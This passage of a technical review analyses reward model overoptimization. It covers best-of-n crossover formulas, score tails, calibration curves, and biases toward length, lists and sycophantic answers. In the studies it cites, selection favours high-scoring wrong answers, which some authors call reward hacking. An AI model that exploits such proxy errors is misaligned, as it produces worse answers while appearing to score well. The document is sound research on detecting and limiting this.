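| Skew-t | 50% | 34% | 56% | 35% |
| Generalized normal | 62% | 28% | 60% | 45% |
| Gumbel | 14% | 16% | 15% | 8% |

At the usual 5% significance level, about 95% of truly normal samples would pass. The actual pass rates were far lower, especially for incorrect answers. For that group, between 9% and 45% of problems passed across the four Skywork models. Splitting the scores into two groups, as the fits by Faria and Smith suggested, still does not produce normal curves on most of these problems.

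Skewness explains part of the misfit. Allowing asymmetry raises the pass rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B's incorrect answers from 9% to 41%, while allowing heavier tails through Student's t barely changes it. The skew-t passed less often than the skew-normal, even though it includes the skew-normal as a special case. Some skew-t fits may therefore have missed the best parameters, or the test may have been stricter for families with more parameters.

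Correct answers may have higher pass rates only because their samples are smaller, which makes departures from normality harder to detect. The fit statistics imply about 300 scores per problem for incorrect answers and fewer, on average, for correct ones. A test on 300 scores also cannot assess the fit in the top one in a thousand, even though 10,000 scores were available.

Yano and colleagues consider the fits reasonable, which is fair for the bulk of the scores. The average log-likelihoods of most families differ by no more than about 0.1 per score, so a normal curve describes the bulk roughly well enough. The argument about large n, however, depends on the tails.

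### Why the wider group wins if scores are normal

Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes selection this way and adds that reward models separate correct from incorrect answers less well on harder questions, where correct answers are also rarer. Yano and colleagues used the same comparison to find what happens as n grows.

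Let correct scores be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect scores normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m normal draws lies near μ + σ√(2 log m) when m is large. If a share p of the answers is correct, the two groups contain about np and n(1 − p) answers. The logarithms of these numbers differ from log n only by constants, which matter less and less as n grows. The lead of the best correct answer over the best incorrect one is then roughly

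(μ_c − μ_w) − (σ_w − σ_c) · √(2 log n).

The difference in means is fixed, but the second term grows without limit. If incorrect scores have the larger spread, their maximum eventually overtakes, however far behind their mean is. Setting the expression to zero gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For RAMO on GSM8K, the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1.2. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, a difference of 0.483. The ratio of these differences is 2.48, half its square is 3.08, and n* is about 22. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on the same problems, the means differ by 3.9 and the standard deviations by 1.255, so the ratio is 3.11, half its square is 4.83, and n* is about 125.

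The exponential makes n* extremely sensitive to the two differences. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on MATH, n* is about 25,000 with Llama 3 8B as the generator, but it exceeds 10⁸⁰ with Pythia 12B because the standard deviations are so close. Incorrect answers have the larger variance in 16 rows, but only nine of these have a crossover below 8,192, the largest n that Yano and colleagues tested.

The crossover is also only a rough guide. They describe it as the n at which the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one, not the n with the highest accuracy. The approximation √(2 log n) overstates the expected maximum for small n (2.49 instead of 1.91 at n = 22), so the real crossover is at a larger n. If half of the answers are correct and RAMO's scores are exactly normal, a direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 75% near n = 7. It is still 71% at n = 22 and stays above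 50% until n exceeds 200.

Gui and colleagues generalize the Gaussian case into an order of priority. Very high scores come mainly from the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, they come mainly from the group with the larger scale. The difference in means determines the group only if shape and scale are both the same. Incorrect answers can therefore get the top score at large n even if correct answers score higher almost everywhere else.

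Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give an exact version that assumes no particular shape. For any score threshold, let F be the fraction of incorrect answers above it and T the fraction of correct answers above it. If T/F approaches a limit L as the threshold rises and both fractions shrink to zero, accuracy under best-of-n approaches

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and L = 10, for example, accuracy levels off at 71%. In the Gaussian case with a wider incorrect group, L is 0. The formula contains only the upper tails, so the variance of all the scores matters only insofar as it indicates what those tails look like. Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy at small n generally does not determine the limit. On one GSM8K question, different scoring models had similar accuracy at small n, but their accuracy diverged as n grew.

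### How skew can remove the crossover

A group's score variance includes the spread from its low-scoring answers, which best-of-n never selects. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers are negatively skewed for all six reward models, and those of correct answers for five. Much of the extra variance among incorrect answers could therefore come from very bad answers with very low scores.

Reversed gamma distributions, for example, can match the mean, variance and skewness of both groups exactly. A gamma distribution has a lower limit and a long upper tail, so a reversed one has a long lower tail and an upper limit, which lies 2/|skewness| standard deviations above the mean. For RAMO on GSM8K, the upper limits are −1.53 for correct answers and −1.56 for incorrect ones, so under this fit only correct answers can score above −1.56.

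The table compares best-of-n accuracy for normal and reversed gamma scores, calculated directly assuming half of the answers are correct. Both columns use RAMO's means and variances.

| n | Normal scores | Reversed gamma scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 88% |
| 100 | 59% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 99% |

The same happens for Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K, where the upper limits are 8.87 for correct answers and 8.65 for incorrect ones. In both worked examples, normal curves imply that accuracy falls to zero, while curves that also match the measured skewness imply that it rises to 100%.

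Real scores need not follow reversed gamma curves. Li and colleagues found that, for answers to whole prompts, a normal curve predicted the highest scores well under two Skywork V2 reward models, even where it did not fit the rest. If the upper tails of correct and incorrect answers are each normal, a crossover can still exist. The formula would then have to use the mean and standard deviation of a normal curve fitted to each group's top scores, which can differ greatly from the mean and standard deviation of all its scores.

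A change of scale can also make scores vary more for incorrect answers than for correct ones (σ_w > σ_c) without affecting best-of-n selection, which depends only on how the answers rank. Suppose that a reward model's internal assessments z are normal with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers, but a higher mean for correct ones. Suppose also that its scores flatten out near the top, as in U = −exp(−z). Correct answers then have the smaller variance in U, and both groups have negative skew, as in the GSM8K data. But U ranks the answers in the same order as z, so accuracy still rises to 100% as n grows.

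Skew can also favor incorrect answers. For Pythia 12B on MATH, Skywork-Qwen-8B's variances are almost equal, but the tail ratio is 0.88 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers may therefore reach the top ranks far earlier than the extremely large n* suggests. The same applies to Skywork-Qwen-4B with this generator. Its correct answers have the larger variance, which should protect against a decline, but its incorrect answers have a longer upper tail relative to their lower tail.

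### Predicted declines and observed accuracy

Yano and colleagues report that in 70.76% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score and a smaller standard deviation than incorrect answers. Under the Gaussian theory, accuracy in these cases should first rise and eventually fall to zero. They call this pattern reward hacking and suggest from the variances that it may be common in practice.

The percentage is how often a condition on means and variances holds, not how often accuracy fell. It includes cases where the difference in spread is tiny and the crossover lies beyond any possible n, and cases where the extra spread may lie entirely among low scores. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point lowers the figure to 57.19%, but this removes the cases with small gaps between means, which tend to have the earliest crossovers.

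To measure accuracy, Yano and colleagues drew n of the 10,000 responses for each pair, selected the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the average accuracy for four reward models, over all pairs and over the subset in which the researchers identified reward hacking.

| Reward model | All pairs, n = 32 | All pairs, n = 8,192 | Declining subset, n = 32 | Declining subset, n = 8,192 |
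|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| RewardBench 2 model | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all pairs, accuracy rose with every doubling of n for all four reward models. In earlier experiments by Brown and colleagues with a different reward model, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH levelled off at around 100 samples.

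These averages show that the Gaussian limit is a poor predictor of accuracy at n = 8,192. Incorrect answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread in another 9.7% of cases, so the theory implies that accuracy eventually falls to zero in a total of about 80% of cases. If it had already done so by n = 8,192, average accuracy could be at most about 20%, but the observed averages are between 34% and 40%.

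However, average accuracy can rise with n even if accuracy falls on many individual problems. When correct answers are rare, a larger n makes the sample more likely to contain one, and the resulting gains can outweigh losses on other problems.

The declining subset includes only pairs whose accuracy fell, so its average accuracy had to fall, whatever the cause. The average therefore does not show that the larger spread of incorrect scores caused the declines, or that declines are common.

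The timing of the decline also suggests an effect of the limited pool of responses. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, accuracy in the subset was 15.3% at n = 1,024, 14.2% at 2,048, 10.7% at 4,096 and 4.9% at 8,192. More than half of the total fall came in the last doubling, when each sample contained most of the pool. If the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses is incorrect and the next few are all correct, that one response lowers accuracy from 59% at n = 4,096 to 18% at n = 8,192, because samples drawn without replacement include it 41% and 82% of the time, respectively. Normally distributed scores would usually produce a more gradual decline.

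Yano and colleagues also used the crossover to decide when to stop sampling. They fit two normal curves to the unlabeled scores, treated the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stopped once n reached the estimated n*, but only if the other curve was wider. With a planned n of 8,192, this reduced sampling by 21% to 32% for the four reward models in the table. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 0.7 points for the RewardBench 2 model and changed by less than 0.1 points for the others.

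In the declining subset, however, stopping early recovered only part of the lost accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, final accuracy was 8.6%, compared with 4.9% without early stopping and a peak of about 16% at smaller n. A reliable estimate of the crossover should have kept accuracy much closer to the peak. The shortfall could come from the Gaussian formula, the attempt to separate the two groups without labels, or declines caused by a single top response.

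Differences between the reward models fit the theory better. Skywork-Qwen-4B, whose variances are in the opposite order on MATH, had the smallest drop in its declining subset. RAMO's estimated crossovers are only 22, 4 and 38 in the three settings, and Yano and colleagues found declines particularly common with it. Six reward models are too few to establish a relationship, but the 2,878 pairs would allow a stronger test. One could estimate n* from half of each pair's responses, measure accuracy on the other half, and check whether the pairs with the earliest predicted crossovers are the ones that decline.

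## Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Optimization selects responses with high proxy scores, so what matters is how wrong the proxy is about those responses. Their errors can be large even when errors average zero over all responses. If several responses are equally good, for example, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If quality and error are independent and normal, the best of n responses has an expected error of

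√(Var(X) · (1 − λ)) · e(n),

where λ is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from true quality, and e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If quality and error both have variance 1, the best of 100 responses has an average error of 1.8.

This overestimate, called the winner's curse, does no harm by itself. In the same example, the selected response has an expected gold reward of 1.8, compared with the base policy's average of 0. Stronger selection does harm only when the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than those scoring slightly lower.

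### The calibration curve

The calibration curve G(u) = E(V given U = u) is the expected gold reward of responses with proxy score u, so the expected error at that score is u − G(u). Where G rises, responses with higher scores are better on average, even if the gold reward rises by less than the score. Where G falls, the expected error grows by more than one point for each extra point of proxy score.

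The calibration curve, plotted against proxy rank instead of score, is the curve m(q) that determines expected gold reward under best-of-n. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of expected gold reward against n never has more turning points than the calibration curve. If the calibration curve never falls, extra samples never lower expected gold reward. If it rises to one peak and then falls, expected gold reward has at most one peak as n grows, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample doesn't raise it.

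The proof uses the fact that an extra response changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. The outcome then changes by the difference in the curve between the two ranks. The expected effect of going from n to n + 1 responses therefore weights the change in the curve at each rank q by qⁿ(1 − q), which is largest at q = n/(n + 1). For example, the effect of going from 99 to 100 responses depends mainly on the curve near the 99th percentile.

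Independent errors whose log density is concave, such as normal errors, never make the best-of-n curve fall as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that any other smooth error density makes it fall for some two-valued gold reward. For Student's t errors, the degrees of freedom largely determine where the curve peaks. They calculate that when half of the answers are correct, accuracy is highest at n = 5 for one degree of freedom, n = 11 for three, and n = 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the scale of the error hardly moved these peaks.

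### When the spread of errors depends on quality

Normal errors can also make the curve fall if their spread depends on quality. Suppose that the error on responses of quality v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). A response of quality v needs an error of u − v to reach the score u. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of this is

−(u − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v) = −u²/(2σ(v)²) + uv/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

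If the spread is the same at every quality level, the u² term cancels in comparisons between levels. The next term, uv/σ², is largest for the highest quality, so extreme scores come from the best responses. If the spread varies between levels, the u² term doesn't cancel, and at high scores it outweighs the other terms. It is least negative where σ(v) is largest, so extreme scores come from the quality level with the widest errors, whether that level is good or bad.

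For example, let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the error have standard deviation 2 when V = 0 and 1 when V = 1. The log-odds that a response with score u has V = 1 are

log 2 + u²/8 − (u − 1)²/2.

| Score u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that V = 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The chance that a response is good peaks at 0.70 at a score of 4/3, which 31% of responses exceed. Best-of-n accuracy, calculated directly, rises from 50% to 59% at n = 3, then falls to 47% at n = 10 and 11% at n = 100. This happens even though the error averages zero for both good and bad responses, and a good response outscores a bad one in 67% of pairs. Swapping the standard deviations of the error in the two groups would make accuracy approach 100% as n grows.

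A small difference in spread may have no practical effect, as with the crossovers that Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada calculated. If the standard deviations are 1.1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the curve starts to fall only at a score of about 5.8, and roughly one response in two million scores higher than that.

The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, in which only responses with V between −1 and 1 have errors, gives a similar result. Its calibration curve, calculated directly, reaches 0.91 at a score of about 1.7, falls to 0.29 near a score of 4, and then rises slowly towards 1, so some gain remains.

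A small change to the example does remove all the gain. Let V be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, with normally distributed error when V = 0 and no error otherwise. Every score above 1 then comes from a response with V = 0, which is the base policy's average. Expected gold reward under best-of-n still rises at first, because some samples contain a response with V = 1 and none that scores higher, but it returns to 0 as n grows.

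### Simulations

Gui and colleagues simulated proxy reward errors whose spread changes with response quality. They drew the gold reward V uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73 and made the standard deviation of the error proportional to either exp(V/√3), which rises with quality, or exp(−V/√3), which falls. They set the overall correlation between proxy and gold reward to six values from 0.5 to 0.95 and drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses for each setting.

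When the spread increased with quality, gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. When the spread decreased with quality, gold reward peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. It then fell by 1.94 at a correlation of 0.5 and by 0.60 at 0.8. Gold reward can't exceed 1.73, so a fall of 1.94 left it below the average of 0, which is worse than choosing at random. The decline at 0.8 occurred even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. At 0.9 and 0.95, the simulation showed no supported decline up to n = 512, although the theory predicts one eventually.

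The researchers also tested a proxy equal to V multiplied by 1 plus normal noise, which makes errors largest at both extremes of quality. If the worst possible V is further from zero than the best, extreme scores come from the worst responses. In the simulation, the worst and best possible V were equally far from zero. The u² terms for the two extremes were therefore equal, and the uv term favoured the best responses, so gold reward kept rising. This shows that larger errors on unusual responses need not cause a decline.

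The distribution of gold reward also affected the results. For each of three distributions, the researchers tested 54 combinations of error type and correlation. Gold reward peaked and then clearly fell in 24 combinations when it was uniformly distributed, 28 when it took two values, and 17 when it was normally distributed. The theorem on error tails assumes bounded gold reward, but normally distributed gold reward has no maximum, so exceptionally good responses can score as high as responses with large errors.

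### Tests on real reward models

In the first test on real reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Three Skywork V2 reward models and the Tülu 3 reward model scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. When the question was included, there was no statistically supported decline in best-of-n accuracy up to n = 256 for any reward model on either dataset.

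The Tülu 3 model had a clear decline on MATH when it was not given the question. To test whether the missing question was the cause, Gui and colleagues then replaced it with a fixed placeholder or a question from another problem. The table compares accuracy among responses with the top 1% of scores with average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Input to the Tülu 3 reward model | Top 1% minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 256 |
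|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points. The placeholder almost eliminates this loss even though it contains no information about the problem, so the missing question can't fully explain it. In the answer-only condition, the answer also replaced the user's message in the chat format, and this unfamiliar format may have caused most of the loss.

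The second test used data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which had found that many reward models overoptimized on MBPP+, the set of short programming problems. The data contain 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Gui and colleagues analysed 13 reward models on each task, or 65 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses minus the accuracy of all 32.

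The tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+. The table gives the excess and the loss in percentage points.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
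| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The last four reward models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Their errors extended beyond the top of the score range, and a random program was more likely to be correct than one they selected. Only Eurus had a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. These results are therefore better evidence that some reward models can't judge code than that good ones fail only at the highest scores.

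Starling is the same 7-billion-parameter model whose scores on chatbot text had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Its scores on code might have been distributed differently, but the failure still shows that light-tailed scores in one setting don't guarantee that high scores will be reliable in another.

### What tail excess detects and misses

Gui and colleagues proposed tail excess as a warning sign. For each combination, they estimated it on half of the prompts, capped n if the estimate was negative, and measured the effect on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six in the table. A softer selection rule that always gives lower-ranked responses some weight did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points.

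A cap chosen on the other half clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves. Tail excess separated these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, statistically indistinguishable from that of tail excess. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, which is below chance, so a wide upper tail was, if anything, a sign that no cap was needed. This is evidence against using the shape of the scores alone to predict harmful errors, at least with 32 responses per prompt.

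Tail excess can miss a decline in accuracy even within the sampled range, because it compares the top responses with the average rather than with those just below them. For example, if average accuracy is 50%, and accuracy is 80% in the second-highest eighth of scores but 60% in the highest, tail excess is +10 points, although a larger n will eventually make selection worse. One of the nine cases where a cap helped came from the science questions, where no reward model had a negative tail excess over all prompts.

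The tail excess also depends on how many top responses it includes. For Eurus, it was negative for the top four responses but slightly positive for the top eight. One combination on the science questions also became negative when only the top two were included. A narrower band detects problems nearer the top, but its estimate is noisier.

Best-of-n data up to some limit can't rule out a decline at larger n, however much data there is. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve there is another that gives almost the same results up to the limit and then returns to its average. For example, a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores barely matters at n = 32 but almost completely determines the result at n = 100,000. Adding more prompts with 32 responses each makes estimates for the observed ranks more precise but doesn't extend them to higher ranks.

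### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimization arises mainly from the inability to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. Their theory has no random error. Each gold reward corresponds to one proxy reward through a fixed function f, and both are uniform between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the KL divergence then depends only on β. The win rate, or chance of beating a random response from the base policy, is

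∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

Here f⁻¹(u), the calibration curve, is the gold reward of responses with proxy reward u. The win rate is therefore an average of this curve, with exponentially greater weight on high proxy scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare proxies that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses, and conclude that a proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

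"High reward" can mean high gold reward or high proxy reward, and the conclusion depends on which is meant. The table gives win rates calculated directly under this theory. Its last column adds a case in which the worst 1% of responses receive the highest scores.

| KL divergence | No errors | Worst 10% reversed | Best 10% reversed | Worst 1% ranked at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
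| 2.9 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 59.7% |
| 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.2% | 1.5% |

If a proxy reward model only confuses the best 10% of responses with each other, strong optimization still selects from that group, which lowers the quality of the selected response by at most 10 percentile points. Quality can collapse only if the proxy ranks bad responses at the top. Preventing collapse therefore depends on the proxy's accuracy among the responses it scores highly, including its ability to recognize bad responses that look excellent.

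In the experiments, the proxy was a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria a response met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two strong responses and added criteria that distinguished them. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "diverse" set added responses from several other strong models.

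Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 judge the results against Qwen3-8B, a much stronger version of the same model. They also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (high-quality pairs) and pairs from the base model (low-quality pairs).

| Rubric refined with | Accuracy, high-quality pairs | Accuracy, low-quality pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
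|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no responses | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the best evidence for the theory. The great pair gave higher accuracy on high-quality responses, slightly lower accuracy on low-quality ones, and a higher win rate in every domain. In longer training runs on health and finance, win rates with the initial rubrics and with rubrics refined using a single pair peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined using four great and diverse pairs, win rates began to fall much later.

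The other comparisons are less clear. Four pairs improved accuracy on both kinds of response, so the gain can't be attributed to high-quality responses alone. Diverse pairs gave the highest win rates. Their accuracy on high-quality responses was slightly lower than that of four ordinary great pairs, but the difference is small enough to be noise. The researchers counted ties as wrong, which is why accuracy can fall below 50%. Extra criteria break ties, so some of the improvement may come from finer scores rather than from correcting misleading ones. A tie between two great responses provides no training signal to prefer either, but it doesn't reward a bad response.

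### Direct measurements of residuals

Grouping responses by proxy score and plotting the residuals U − V in each group would directly test the assumptions about error. The average residual in each group gives the calibration curve, and the plot would also show whether residuals become more skewed or more spread out at high scores. No published study of reward models appears to report the shape, skew and spread of residuals by score.

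When answers are either correct or incorrect, the calibration curve G determines the whole error distribution at each score, because the error at score u is u − 1 with probability G(u) and u otherwise. When quality is graded, the curve determines only the average error at each score. Two proxies can therefore have the same calibration curve even if one makes small errors on every high-scoring response and the other makes very large errors on a few.

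*Poolwise* (2026) reports that five human ratings of each response explained 31% to 42% of the variance in reward scores within prompts. The rest can't all be reward model error, because human ratings are noisy and may omit qualities that people value. These percentages also don't show how large or common errors are in the tails, including among the highest-scoring responses.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares language models' scores for exam essays with human marks, grouping the essays by human mark. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models scored the lowest-marked fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human marks and the highest-marked fifth 216 points below. According to the study, noise in the human marks produces the same pattern. An essay in the top group is more likely than average to have received a generous mark, so a second opinion will tend to be lower. To check for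 this, the study groups another set of essays by one person's marks and compares the models' scores with a second person's marks.

Grouping responses by proxy score avoids this bias. Noise in the human ratings doesn't change the calibration curve if it averages zero and is independent of the proxy score. But it widens the residuals and can hide the shape of their distribution, so measuring spread and skew would require several ratings of each response.

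Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used data of this kind for summaries, translations and stories. In most tests, one person's rating was the proxy and the average of the other ratings was the gold reward. They predicted how much gold reward would rise as they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, using

gain ≈ A√K + BK,

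where K is the KL divergence. A depends on the covariance between proxy and gold reward, and B measures how the gain curve bends. If the two rewards are jointly normal, B is zero.

Their results can be used to test whether error is uncorrelated with quality, as it would be if the two were independent. The table compares the average error of two predictions at K = 0.10, in the units of each dataset's ratings.

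| Dataset | Actual gain | Prediction error, assuming uncorrelated error | Prediction error, A and B estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.017 |
| Translations | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.085 |
| Stories | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The assumption worked fairly well for stories, but poorly for summaries and very poorly for translations. Noise in the gold ratings could explain part of the failure, because it enters the residual U − V with a minus sign. This makes gold reward and error negatively correlated even if the proxy's mistakes are independent of quality.

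Choi and colleagues also used a Skywork reward model as the proxy for human ratings of summaries. Including B reduced the prediction error by 27%, which suggests that the model's scores and the human ratings were not jointly normal. However, the test pooled summaries of different articles, so differences between prompts could have contributed to this result.

A direct estimate of the calibration curve also showed no sign of a downturn, since a version constrained never to fall predicted gains about as well as more flexible versions. But a KL divergence of 0.10, about half that of best-of-2, is too small to test the scores that strong optimization reaches.

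## Errors that depend on response features, model and policy

If errors are independent of quality, a response's quality doesn't help predict its error. Features such as length can break this independence, because a reward model may overrate long responses and length may also affect how good a response is. A feature can also raise scores by improving responses, without causing any error, so scores alone can't show whether a feature causes errors.

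### Length, score and error

Since U = V + X, the covariance of any feature F with the proxy score has two parts:

Cov(F, U) = Cov(F, V) + Cov(F, X).

A positive correlation between length and score therefore doesn't show that a reward model overrates long answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. If an extra sentence raises V as much as it raises U, the error is unrelated to length. Forcing the correlation to zero would then make the reward model underrate long answers.

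A reward model's error can depend on response length and still be independent of quality, for example when the model gives a bonus for length and length is unrelated to quality. The independence assumption usually fails when the same feature affects both error and quality.

The effect of length on reward model scores is hard to measure because long responses also differ from short ones in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite each response to change one attribute and then rewrite the result to change it back. They compared the scores of the two rewrites so that side effects such as corrected typos would cancel out. For several leading reward models of the time, the effect of length was much smaller than the raw score difference between long and short responses had suggested.

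*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added human judgements, so we can estimate how response features relate to error. The study used the same double rewriting to create pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored them. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. With both sets of choices on a standard scale, the features' covariance with the error is 0.36 − (−0.12) = 0.48. The reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

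Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, the strongest preference reported. They contradicted people on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, because people preferred lists about as often. But two judges who each chose the list 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The low rate therefore shows that the reward models' average preference for lists was about right, but it is weak evidence that they recognized when a list made an answer worse.

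### Errors with correctness held fixed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, isolated the effect of length on error by keeping gold reward constant. For each GSM8K problem, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose one averaging 477. If gold reward is correctness, both correct versions have V = 1, so any difference between their scores is error.

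All five reward models had length-related errors, but in different directions. An older OpenAssistant model was much more likely to rank the correct answer above the incorrect one when the correct answer was verbose, while several newer models were less likely to. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove the preference for length from training data went too far. Part of the newer models' penalty could be legitimate, since few people want a 477-word answer to a grade-school problem, but it sometimes led the models to rank wrong answers above right ones.

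Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models they describe as overcorrected, still had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score on RewardBench 2, although the link between length and error was negative in another dataset. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might have tried to reduce it and made the negative link between length and error stronger.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

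Scores also depended on how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others. The correlation between this measure and the reward score had an average size of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This correlation may not reflect error, since some styles may be better than others. Still, sensitivity to style may be one reason why Eurus-RM-7B's top scores were reliable for one language model's code and unreliable for another's.

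Corrections for length can also fail when they are estimated across all prompts, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that estimates the relationship between length and score across all prompts and removes it. On a set of chatbot prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts, all four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers within prompts, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

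### What averaging reward models removes

Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels errors that differ between them. If the errors of k models each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

For example, if σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging does not reduce the error that all the models share, which is likely to include any preference they all learned from the same data.

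Early experiments are consistent with this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimization in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could disagree about the responses of an optimized policy. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because members with the same pretraining shared more errors. But no ensemble eliminated overoptimization, since some errors were common to all members. One result of these common errors was a growing share of answers formatted as lists.

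Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove shared errors either. Each model's error is S + Eᵢ, where S is common to all the models. The error of the average score is S plus the average of the Eᵢ, and the error of the lowest score is S plus the smallest Eᵢ.

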